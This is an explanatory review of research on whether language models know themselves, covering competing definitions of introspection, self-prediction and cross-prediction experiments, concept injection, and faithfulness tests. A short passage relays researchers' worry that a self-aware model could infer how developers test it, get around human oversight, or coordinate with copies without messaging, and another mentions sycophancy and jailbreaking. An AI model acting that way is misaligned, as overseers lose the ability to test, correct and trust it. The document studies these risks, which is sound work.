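# How accurately language models know themselves, and whether newer models do it better

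## What self-knowledge means in a language model and how it is tested

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers train it on very large collections of writing and then turn it into an assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. People can ask the assistant about itself, such as whether it knows a subject, how it reached an answer, or what it would do if a user pressed it to lie. The answer is a self-report, which here means anything a model says about its own behavior, abilities or internal state. Researchers try to measure how often self-reports are true and where their accuracy comes from. A model might describe itself correctly because its training data described models like it. It might also draw on internal information that an outside observer cannot use, and only this would resemble what people call introspection. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests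 Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) points out that the word has no settled definition even for humans.

### From text to the next token

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The textbook account by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, goes on as follows. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers (12 or more in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model). In each layer an attention mechanism brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a small feed-forward network then reworks each position separately. Every layer adds its result to what it received, so each position carries a running sum up through the stack, which researchers call the residual stream. From the last layer the model computes a score *z*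 for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*T* is the sampling temperature, which the person running the model sets. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out and makes the text more erratic. The software draws one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next.

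Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes. Researchers can record them and look for directions that correspond to particular ideas, called concept vectors. For example, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, obtained a concept vector for "all caps" by recording a Claude model's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracting its activations on a control prompt.

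Attention gives later positions access to activations from earlier ones, including information that never appeared in the visible text. A model's self-report can therefore, in principle, depend on its internal state. But the model also receives every token it produces as input, so it can draw conclusions about itself from its own output, as can anyone else with the transcript. Much of the disagreement over how to define self-knowledge is about whether such conclusions should count.

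### Training and chain of thought

A new model starts with random parameters. In pretraining, developers run it through up to trillions of tokens and adjust the parameters so that it predicts each next token better. The resulting base model can continue text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a better one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the main methods as supervised fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalizes others based on human preference or whether an answer is correct.

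Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a chosen set of examples. It typically takes minutes to hours, according to van Duijn and colleagues, while pretraining a large commercial model can take months. A researcher can therefore quickly give a model a new habit and then ask the model about it. Some developers also release their models' parameters for download. Outsiders can inspect and alter the activations of these open-weight models, but only the company can do so for other models.

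Many recent models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning that sits dry until it drowns. A model that didn't write intermediate steps answered "sugar cube", while a reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean. Chains of thought complicate research on self-knowledge because a model can carry out a task in writing, read the result and report it, which takes no special knowledge of itself.

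### Why a fluent self-description proves little

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times while revising, which it had no means of doing. A human poet might have written the same list, and the model was most likely imitating the many human reports of inner life in its training data. Lindsey calls such data a "playbook" for acting like an introspective agent. Scientific American reported a similar case, in which Claude described the textbook method when asked how it had solved an equation, although its internal computation had been different.

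A plausible self-report with no basis in the state it describes is a confabulation. Psychologists have documented confabulation in people since the 1970s. False reports are easier to catch, but a true report can also lack that basis. For example, a model that calls itself a transformer-based language model is correct, but Lindsey notes that it could have learned to say this in training, without inspecting its own architecture. So an experimenter who finds an accurate self-report still has to show what made it accurate.

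### Privileged access

Philosophers call the way people know their own minds privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of hunger. You know you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face, your words or a physiological measurement. A language model has privileged access if it can use information about itself that an equally informed outside observer cannot.

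Definitions differ in what they count as an "equally informed" observer. Aoki and colleagues give the observer only the model's input and output texts. A model has strict privileged access to a quantity if such an observer cannot reliably recover it, but the model can because its internal states encode it. *Introspective Interpretability* (Li, 2024) instead gives a second model the same inputs and outputs and the same resources for training and use, and requires the first model to describe itself more faithfully than the second model describes it. Without equal resources, the second model could do worse merely because it had less training. Equal resources also mean that simulating itself and describing the result does not count as privileged access for the first model, since the second could run the same simulation.

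### The competing definitions

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) says that a model M1 knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not. The paper gives three examples. Reporting that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6 is not introspection, because many models can work it out. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" very probably isn't either, because the developer is likely to have put it in the training data or the prompt. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" could be introspective, unless the training data included many corrections of the model's multiplication, from which M2 could draw the same conclusion.

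This definition does not specify a mechanism. Binder and colleagues suggest self-simulation, in which the model computes the answer it would give and then a property of that answer. The definition is also hard to apply strictly. Their M2 did not have all of M1's training data, and they assumed that examples of M1's behavior would work about as well.

Lindsey wants to reserve the word for access to internal states, and prefers "self-modeling" or "self-knowledge" for facts about what a model would do in some scenario. His definition has four criteria:

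- *Accuracy.* The description must be true. A model that claims knowledge it lacks fails here.
- *Grounding.* The description must causally depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different description. The memorized remark about being a transformer fails.
- *Internality.* The causal path must not run through the model's own output. A model that infers from its strange earlier replies that a user has jailbroken it (tricked it past its safeguards) fails, however useful the inference.
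- *Metacognitive representation.* The model must represent the fact about its own state before or while it reports it. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", and then asks what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" out of sheer bias toward the word, having registered nothing about itself.

The fourth criterion is the hardest to test, and Lindsey acknowledges offering only indirect evidence for it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) still adopts all four criteria. It uses a task in which the researchers change the model's hidden states but keep the visible text fixed, so the model can't infer the answer from the text.

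Comșa and Shanahan use a much less demanding definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. Their example is sampling temperature. They told Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered LOW. At a high setting it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH. Temperature is a useful example because humans have nothing like it, so the model cannot simply be copying human introspective reports. The user also sets it each time, so the model cannot have learned the value in training. The setting affects the style of the sentence, which in turn affects the verdict. Lindsey's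 internality criterion rules out this causal path because it runs through the output, but Comșa and Shanahan accept it. Some philosophical accounts hold that people also learn about their own minds by applying to themselves the methods they use to understand others.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample to the thin definition. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, then wakes them and shows them the reading, and the person correctly concludes that they have a fever. This counts as introspection under the thin definition, though few people would call it that. The paper's thicker definition requires a process that yields information about internal states more reliably than any process that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less.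 The motive for this requirement is practical, because a self-report gives an external evaluator no new information if another model could reach the same verdict from the same transcript.

They also reran the temperature task on four GPT and Gemini models, at settings from 0 to 2, and varied the kind of sentence requested. Whatever the real setting, every model nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence. In a second experiment, the models judged their own temperature no better than other models judged it, but accuracy was no better than chance in either case, so this result can't show whether models have an advantage in judging themselves. The first result is stronger evidence against the temperature example, because it shows that the reports followed the style the user asked for. Comșa and Shanahan had offered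 their transcripts as a conceptual illustration and never measured accuracy, so their definition still stands, but their main example seems weak even by the thin standard.

By 2026 the debate had turned to whether privileged access is enough for introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that it is necessary but not sufficient. A language model uses hidden states in everything it does. When it classifies a film review as positive, for example, it reads out an internal representation of sentiment, and nobody calls that introspection. They therefore also require second-order computation, meaning that the report must come from a representation that is *about* another representation. They compare this to programming, where an ordinary program uses the values in its memory and a "reflective" program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on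 them. This requirement is close to Lindsey's fourth criterion, and correct answers alone cannot meet it, because a crude rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold could also be right every time. Singh and colleagues accept that there are looser notions of introspection that are easier to satisfy, but they are addressing the stronger sense suggested by phrases like "introspective awareness".

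A workable middle position treats introspection as accurate self-report that depends on the model's internal state through privileged access. This excludes the thermometer and the memorized fact. Whether the model also has a second-order representation of its state is a separate question for each result.

### Four kinds of test

The experiments fall into four groups, which differ mostly in how the experimenter comes to know the right answer.

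**Predicting outputs.** The experimenter asks the model about the reply it would give to a prompt, then runs the prompt in a separate conversation and compares the prediction with the actual reply. This is self-prediction; when a different model makes the forecast, it is cross-prediction. In one example from Binder and colleagues, the prompt is the opening of a sentence, "Early in 1931, the", and the model is asked for the second character of its continuation. The experimenter asks for a property of the reply because a model asked for the reply itself could just answer the prompt instead of predicting its answer. Scores also need a baseline, because if a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always guessing "even" is right 80% of the time.

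In some tests, a model predicts how it tends to behave or whether it can answer a question correctly. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured models' behavior across nine evaluations, including caving to pushback and lying under pressure, and had the models predict their own rates. As a generic-subject control, it also asked them the same questions about capable AI agents in general. If the generic answer predicts a model's behavior as well as its answer about itself does, the model has shown knowledge of AI assistants, not of itself in particular.

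Researchers can test self-knowledge by fine-tuning a model into a habit and then asking it to describe the habit. In the best-known case, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risk-seeking decisions and found that the models could describe that tendency when asked (summarized in Lederman and Mahowald, 2026, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*). The experimenters know the right answer because they chose the training examples.

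**Reporting internal states.** The experimenter changes the model's activations directly, usually by adding a vector that represents a concept (concept injection), and asks whether the model detects the change. The correct answer is therefore about the network's internal state rather than its behavior.

Success in one group does not guarantee success in another, and a result that meets one definition of introspection may not meet another. If a model predicts the second character of its own responses better than any other model does, it may have introspected by Binder and colleagues' standard, but Lindsey would call the result self-modeling.

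### What "newer" can mean, and why a trend would matter

Talk of model generations often conflates size, release date and capability. Size is the number of parameters, and capability is how well a model performs on tasks in general. For years, newer models were generally also larger and more capable, but this pattern has weakened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes most of the past decade's progress to larger training runs, and much of the recent progress to reasoning training and to letting models process a problem for longer. It also describes distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". A recent small model can therefore outperform an older, larger one.

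Lindsey found the best results in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, but he warns that Claude models differ in many ways and that post-training strongly affects the scores. Some older models tended to refuse introspective exercises, and variants trained not to refuse did better. A newer model's higher score may therefore reflect better elicitation, meaning prompts or training that bring out an ability the model already had, rather than improved self-knowledge.

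Better self-knowledge in newer models, if it is real, would bring both benefits and risks for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Li imagines a doctor asking a model what led to its diagnosis, without needing specialist tools to examine the network. Binder and colleagues worry that a model with good self-knowledge could infer how its developers are testing it, get around human oversight, or coordinate with copies of itself without exchanging messages.

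## Whether a model predicts its own answers better than another model trained on them

Research on this question mostly starts from an experiment that Binder and colleagues ran in 2024 on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 70B. These models are now old, so their scores don't show what a current model can do. But researchers still use the design, and the main objections to it still apply.

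### The hypothetical question

The experimenter gives the model an ordinary prompt, for example "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji", and records its answer, say "Togo". In a separate conversation, where the model can't see that answer, the experimenter quotes the prompt and asks what the second character of the model's response would be. The correct prediction is "o".

Other questions ask for the first or third character of the response, one of its first three words, or whether it would begin with a vowel. If the prompt is a multiple-choice question, the experimenter may ask whether the model would have picked either B or D. In one question about values, the model decides whether a company should charge customers for software updates, and in the hypothetical version the experimenter asks whether it would have chosen the more wealth-seeking option.

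Predicting a property of an answer is much harder than repeating the answer. In the comments under their forum post *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, the researchers reported that GPT-3.5 could reproduce its own answers fairly well but struggled to extract a property from them. They also did not allow chain of thought, so the model had to work out the answer and extract the property in a single forward pass (one run through the network's layers).

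Without extra training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer for the model, dataset and property in question. Only GPT-4o did slightly better. Results were somewhat better on an earlier test from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of tests of what models know about themselves and their circumstances, which Rudolf Laine and colleagues released in July 2024. Lindsey writes that several models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, did "somewhat well" at predicting their own outputs. Laine and colleagues also asked models which of two decision rules they would follow in scenarios where both applied equally well, and every model did only marginally better than chance.

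### Training a model on its own behavior

Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model to predict itself. They ran the model on ordinary prompts, extracted the properties of its answers, and built about 30,000 training examples, each pairing a hypothetical question with the correct property. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%, and the other models improved by similar amounts.

These scores come from datasets that were not used in training. The training examples came from six datasets: Wikipedia sentences to complete, sequences of countries, sequences of colors, school science questions, and two sets of dilemmas about wealth and power. The test used six others, including sentences from stories, sequences of animals, exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU, and dilemmas about short-term gain and self-preservation. A model therefore could not pass by remembering its training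 examples. But the test tasks closely resemble the training tasks, since naming the next animal is much like naming the next country, and the properties were the same. The test therefore shows that the skill carries over to new content in similar tasks.

At 49.4% accuracy, the trained GPT-4o was wrong about itself slightly more often than it was right. One commenter on the forum post thought this was very low for a model with real access to itself, since it should soon discover that it only has to run the query. The researchers replied that the model must also extract the property from the result. They added that OpenAI's models give varying answers even at temperature 0. They tried to correct for this by sampling repeatedly, but the variation still limits how high a score can go.

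### Cross-training a second model

Higher accuracy after training doesn't show privileged access, because the model might have learned from 30,000 examples how it tends to answer. Another model could learn the same thing, so Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the first model's answers.

They took the Llama 70B that they had already trained to predict itself and recorded its behavior again, since the training had changed its answers slightly. Then they fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer hypothetical questions about this Llama, with the same number and mix of examples, and tested both models on Llama's behavior in the held-out datasets. If the examples were the only source of knowledge, Llama should have had no consistent advantage over GPT-4o. But Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model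 overall.

| Target model | Self-prediction before training | Self-prediction after training | Cross-prediction by another trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| GPT-4 | not reported here | 48.6% | 34.9% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.3% | 37.3% | 0.8 points below self-prediction |

The comparison has to run in both directions. If only Llama had beaten GPT-4o, Llama might just be better at this kind of question, or the training settings might have suited it better. Neither explanation works when each model predicts its own behavior better than the other does. GPT-3.5 is the exception, with an advantage that is statistically significant but only 0.8 points. This may mean that the effect needs a capable model, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

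Binder and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- *Too little training data for the outsider.* GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama stopped improving meaningfully after about 10,000 examples and leveled off at 35.2%, still 13 points below Llama's own score.
- *A confusing question.* The cross-trained model had to answer questions about what "you" would say when the correct answer was what a different model would say. A forum commenter raised this problem, and the researchers admitted that they hadn't tested it. In the published version they did, replacing "you" with "another model" while GPT-4o predicted GPT-4. Accuracy went from 34.9% to 35.7%.
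- *A head start.* A model might have known more about itself from the beginning, through memorization. The weak scores before training count against this.
- *Simple habits.* If the target followed an easy rule, such as repeating the last item in a sequence, then a capable outsider would have learned the rule too.
- *More predictable behavior.* Self-prediction training might make a model's answers less varied and so easier to guess. The advantage remained when the researchers chose prompts on which the trained and untrained models varied about equally.

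These checks make it hard to attribute the gap to a flaw in the second model's training. They do not address the most serious objection, which is based on how different the two models were to begin with.

### Calibration and changed behavior

Two further experiments tested whether the self-trained models knew things that their training examples could not have taught them.

The first concerned probabilities. The training examples contained only the model's answer at temperature 0, so they had no information about how often it would give its second or third choice. Suppose a model, when asked to name an animal, says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. "Cat" and "bat" both have "a" as their second letter, so a perfectly calibrated model would predict "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. In general, the predicted probability of a value *v* should equal the total probability of all the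 answers *y* that have it:

$$P(\text{property}=v)=\sum_{y:\,f(y)=v}P(y)$$

Here *f(y)* is the property of answer *y*, such as its second letter. The researchers sampled each of 1,000 held-out prompts 20 times at temperature 1 and measured the mean absolute deviation between the predicted and actual probabilities, where lower is better. For Llama 70B on the animal task, the deviation was 23.0 without training, 21.3 after cross-prediction training and 8.7 after self-prediction training. The self-trained models' predictions also matched their second and third most likely behaviors.

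A model could not easily get this result by memorizing typical answers. But Llama improved less on other properties, and a forum commenter pointed out that GPT-4o's curve was hardly better than the untrained model's for behaviors with a probability of 40% or less. The researchers agreed that the calibration was imperfect.

In the second experiment, the researchers changed the model's behavior and checked whether its self-predictions changed too. They fine-tuned the self-trained GPT-4o on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples contained no hypothetical questions. The fine-tuning also changed how GPT-4o answered other prompts, and the researchers asked it to predict its answers to the prompts it now answered differently. Its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. GPT-4 gave similar results and GPT-3.5 weaker ones.

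The size of the effect varied a lot by property. For the third character of the response, the predictions matched the new behavior 24.9% of the time and the old behavior 18.3%. For the questions about values, the figures were 76.0% and 24.0%. Those questions have only two answers, so random guessing would match each behavior 50% of the time.

This result rules out the idea that GPT-4o had only stored facts about its former self. Binder and colleagues still call it indirect evidence of introspection, because it depends on the assumption that another model trained on the same data would not have changed in the same way.

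### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models predict their own answers by simulating themselves. For example, a model might be asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". Its earlier layers would compute the word it would have produced, "Fuji", and its later layers would extract the "u". The first step would use the same machinery that normally produces the answer, so a change in the model's behavior would automatically change its prediction. The calibration result suggests that the model simulates a distribution over possible answers instead of a single one. The researchers did not look inside the networks to test the self-simulation hypothesis.

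In the forum discussion, a commenter called Thane argued for a simpler explanation, that fine-tuning may just have taught the models to ignore the words "if you were asked". The question would then become "What is the third letter of the next country after Laos, Peru, Fiji?", which takes two steps of reasoning but no self-knowledge. Models can also name the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton", which isn't considered introspection.

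The researchers conceded that the words "if you were asked" may not matter. But they replied that any capable model can learn who Clinton's mother was, because the fact is in the training data, whereas GPT-4o could not predict the letter in Llama's answer well even after training on thousands of Llama's other answers. The two sides roughly agree about what happens in the network but disagree about whether to call it introspection.

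The definitions also differ on whether self-simulation counts as privileged access. Singh and colleagues say it does, because an observer can't recover the simulated response from the prompt, but they also require a second-order representation, and a model can simulate itself without one. Under Li's definition, self-simulation isn't privileged access.

Thane proposed a test to distinguish the two accounts. Someone who dislikes violent films can predict that they will pan a slasher movie without composing the review in their head. A model with a similar high-level picture of itself should be able to predict features of a long response without simulating all of it.

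### Where self-prediction failed

Binder and colleagues asked models to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, the length of a response, and whether their review of a given film would be positive, negative or neutral. Most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. They had trouble even with short outputs when the property came late, as with the third word of a response. These failures would be expected if models predict their answers by simulating themselves, because a single forward pass can't work through a whole story or review. The failures also leave little reason to think that these models could draw on general knowledge of their own tastes and habits.

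The models also failed at the more practical task of predicting their own sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to go along with what a user seems to believe or want. When Binder and colleagues asked them, they could not tell whether biasing text in a prompt, or a user's follow-up "Are you sure?", would sway their answers. The researchers left all of these harder properties out of the comparison between self-prediction and cross-prediction, because a model that cannot predict a property at all cannot show an advantage in predicting it.

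The training also didn't transfer to most other tests of self-knowledge. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, the trained models improved at a task similar to the ones they had trained on. They did not improve consistently on the remaining tasks, or on a test of whether copies of a model can coordinate without communicating. If self-prediction training had given the models a general ability to introspect, it should have helped on more of these tests.

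Later experiments with the same design have not always found an advantage for self-prediction either. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), where models predicted answers to altered prompts, Qwen3-8B predicted Llama-3.1-8B's answers as well as Llama did, and vice versa. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), the predictor's general capability mattered at least as much as whether it was predicting itself.

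### Comparing judgments about language with probabilities

Binder and colleagues compared models from different companies or generations, which differ in training data, architecture and post-training. GPT-4o may therefore have predicted Llama badly only because the two models are so different. The first commenter on the forum post made this point with an analogy. If you split a dataset at random into two halves and fit a linear regression and a logistic regression to each, the two linear models will probably agree with each other more than either agrees with a logistic one, but that would not mean linear regression is introspective.

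Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, turned this worry into an experiment. (It is a separate paper from the temperature study by Song, Lederman and colleagues.) They chose language because a model's knowledge of it can be measured in two independent ways. Take this pair of sentences:

- "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk."
- "The keys to the cabinet is on the desk."

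The *direct* method never asks the model anything. It compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences:

$$\Delta\text{Direct}=\log P(S_1)-\log P(S_2)$$

A positive value means that the model is more likely to produce the first sentence. This is the ground truth about the model's internal preference. The *meta* method puts a question to the model, such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", and has it answer 1 or 2. The researchers asked in both orders, because models often favor whichever option comes first, and averaged the two preferences:

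$$\Delta\text{Meta}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{P(\text{"1"}\mid p_1)}{P(\text{"2"}\mid p_1)}+\log\frac{P(\text{"2"}\mid p_2)}{P(\text{"1"}\mid p_2)}\right]$$

The first sentence is option 1 in prompt *p*₁ and option 2 in *p*₂. If a model can introspect on its knowledge of language, its ΔMeta should follow its own ΔDirect more closely than it follows another model's.

Song and colleagues tested this on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They did not fine-tune the models. For every pair of models A and B, including each model paired with itself, they computed the correlation between A's answers and B's probabilities.

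The researchers then controlled for similarity, because a model is always most similar to itself and its answers might fit its own probabilities best for that reason alone. They sorted the pairs into five groups: a model paired with itself, two training runs of one model differing only in random seed, a base model and its assistant version, other members of a family, and unrelated models. They also measured similarity as the correlation between the two models' ΔDirect scores, then used a regression to test whether being the same model had an effect beyond this similarity.

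### No same-model effect

The first experiment used 1,048 sentence pairs from a grammar benchmark and from examples in a linguistics journal. All the models agree on easy pairs, so those pairs can't provide evidence of introspection. The main analysis therefore covered the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed.

Both methods identified the grammatical sentence well above chance, but they agreed only weakly with each other. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was around 0.25. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. So a model's judgment of a sentence, even when correct, is a poor guide to how likely the model is to produce that sentence.

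A model's answers also correlated no more strongly with its own probabilities than with those of its close relatives. The correlation was significantly lower only for unrelated models, by about 0.03. Once the regression accounted for similarity, same-model pairs did slightly worse than expected compared with other members of the family and with unrelated models. That reversal is weak evidence, because a model's similarity to itself is exactly 1, the end of the scale, where a straight-line fit can easily be off.

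The second experiment used a simpler task: the model chose between two words to continue a text. Song and colleagues built four sets of 1,000 items, from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. In one Wikipedia item, the choice was whether Van Gogh surprised a woman by proposing "marriage" or "fielder". Ordinary text has an obvious right answer that every model can identify, which could mask introspection. Knowledge of English could hardly explain a model agreeing with its own probabilities on the nonsense and random items, because they have no right answer. The experiment again found no same-model effect in any of the four sets, or among models with at least 70 billion parameters.

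Larger models' answers tended to fit every model's probabilities better, not just their own. This seems to reflect a better grasp of the question, or of English. A study that compared each model's answers only with its own probabilities could therefore mistake general competence for self-knowledge.

The closest available comparison was between OLMo models from separate training runs, which used the same data in a different order. Across all the datasets, comparing a model with itself rather than with one from another run changed the correlation by about 0.01 at most, and no effect was statistically significant.

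### How much the objection takes away

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Binder and colleagues found little self-knowledge in models that had not been fine-tuned to predict their own answers, and Song and colleagues tested only such models. Fine-tuning may bring out an ability that prompting alone does not. In the forum thread, Binder and colleagues call their training a form of elicitation, since more examples stopped helping beyond a certain point. Song and colleagues acknowledge that another setting, such as larger closed models, might produce a positive result.

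Their questions were also less clearly about the self. "Is this sentence grammatical?" is about English, so a model can answer it correctly without consulting its own tendencies. Some prompts asked "Which sentence are you more likely to produce?", but the main analysis averaged over all the prompts, which could dilute an effect limited to those. A null result here is therefore weaker evidence against self-prediction in Binder and colleagues' sense than against using models' grammatical judgments to study their internal knowledge.

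Song and colleagues, however, have the stronger design on the question of similarity, because an OLMo sibling has the same training data as the model it is compared with, whereas GPT-4o had only a sample of Llama's behavior. A forum commenter had objected that everything about a model follows from its training data, so no fact could meet Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection. The researchers answered that random variation in training also shapes a model. If so, the facts that a model could know only by introspection are those on which it differs from its siblings, and Song and colleagues found no advantage in self-prediction on those. But the siblings' probabilities were almost identical, so a model could know very little about itself that it would not also know about them.

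Combining the two designs would come closer to settling the matter. Researchers could train a model to predict itself, train its sibling on the same examples, and compare them on prompts where the two give different answers. If the sibling did as well, similarity would explain the advantage. Neither team ran this test. The changed-behavior experiment provides some relevant evidence, because the altered GPT-4o was closely related to the version before the change and still predicted its new answers better than its old ones. But the researchers did not test how well the earlier version would have predicted the new answers.

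Van Duijn and colleagues call the evidence for privileged access from the two studies mixed. Lindsey thinks the studies are compatible. In his view, models predict themselves better than other models predict them because a model has privileged access to its own learned abstractions, but neither study shows that a model is explicitly aware of its own processing. This would explain why GPT-4o remained so much worse than Llama at predicting Llama's answers, even after training on thousands of them, since it still had to work out each new answer with its own abstractions. A sibling model with nearly the same abstractions should predict a model's answers almost as well as the model itself does, and the OLMo results are consistent with that.

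## Self-prediction tests on newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 used newer models and other kinds of questions, and their results conflict. Two of them trained the same small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but reached opposite conclusions about whether a model has an advantage in predicting itself.

### Predicting words, verdicts and prompts

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) tested commercial and open-weight models without fine-tuning them. A model's policy, π(a|s), is the probability it gives to each possible next token *a* after the text *s*. A model has *policy introspection* if it can accurately compute some property *f* of its policy, f(π(a|s), s), when asked directly and without chain of thought. For example, if *f* is "the second word of the reply", the model passes by naming the second word it would write. This definition doesn't require privileged access,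 so evidence for privileged access has to come from comparing models with each other.

Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks:

- *K-th word.* The model predicts a particular word of its own reply, such as the third.
- *Ethical dilemmas.* The model reads a dilemma with two options and predicts the probabilities it would give them after reasoning step by step. The researchers average ten such runs to get the correct answer. They generated 750 dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three judge models disagreed strongly.
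- *Prompt reconstruction.* The model sees one of its own replies and picks out which of several paraphrased questions produced it.
- *Heads-Up.* The model writes ten indirect clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word.

The last two tasks test "inverse" introspection, where the model reasons backward from an output to the input behind it.

Overall, models predicted their own behavior better than other models did (p = 0.021). Naphade and colleagues define the comparison score in the text as the mean of all the other models' scores, but in the figure caption as the average of "the best-scoring models". A mean over all the others includes weak predictors, which a capable model would beat even without a self-advantage. Strong and weak models roughly cancel out over the whole set, so the overall result could still reflect a real self-advantage, but it would not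 show that any particular model beats its best competitor. The result is stronger if the caption is right.

Newer models do not consistently lead the ranking. Grok 4.1 Fast has the highest average (66.9%), but it is just ahead of the much older Llama 3.3 70B (66.7%) and GPT-4o (66.3%). Gemini 3 Flash (62.6%) is about level with Gemini 2.5 Flash (62.4%) and does far worse on the K-th word task (42.6% against 56.0%). Grok's lead comes from prompt reconstruction, where it scored 60.7% and no other model reached 50%. All the models scored above 90% on Heads-Up, so that task barely separates them.

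It is also unclear whether the ranking measures self-knowledge. The table has an extra row labeled "Self Introspection", at 64.2%, with no explanation. Naphade and colleagues write that Qwen3 235B had considerably lower self-introspection than every other model, yet it ranks fourth. Each model's row may show its average score at predicting all the models, with the extra row showing the average score for self-prediction. If so, self-prediction scored above the ten models' average by about 2 points on the K-th word and 6 on the dilemmas, but below it by about 4 points on prompt reconstruction and 1 on Heads-Up.

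GPT-5.2's predictions of the verdicts it would reach after reasoning were closer to those verdicts than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has latent access to its long-term policy, but they did not include an outside model in this comparison. Their follow-up on Qwen3-32B suggests a simpler explanation. Asking that model to predict its later verdict spread its attention over more of the text, and copying this attention pattern into an ordinary run reproduced 23.9% of the shift in its answer. They conjecture that the wider attention leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, the model may have predicted its reasoned verdict by analyzing the dilemma more carefully, which requires no self-knowledge.

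### Explanations as evidence about the model

Another test of self-knowledge is whether a model's explanation of one answer helps a reader predict its other answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that judges whether a patient has heart disease. If the model changes its verdict for a patient who differs only in age, a faithful explanation of the first verdict should mention age.

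In their experiment, a second model (the predictor) sees a case, the first model's answer, and a similar case. It predicts the first model's answer to the similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is called Normalized Simulatability Gain:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Acc is the predictor's accuracy. If explanations raised it from 70% to 80%, the NSG would be one third, because accuracy would have risen by 10 of the 30 percentage points available. A negative NSG means the explanations lowered the predictor's accuracy.

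Mayne and colleagues ran this test on 18 models, including the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, using 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas. Both cases in a pair came from real data, and in most datasets they differed in at most two features. Averaged over five predictors, NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% across the models, so every model's explanations helped the predictors.

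But any sensible explanation might help a reader, whoever wrote it, so the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. NSG fell in every family, by 4.3 points for GPT-5, 3.0 for Qwen 3, 2.7 for Gemini 3, 2.3 for Claude 4.5 and 1.7 for Gemma 3. These differences are statistically significant but small. For GPT-5, NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, so another model's explanations helped nearly nine tenths as much as its own.

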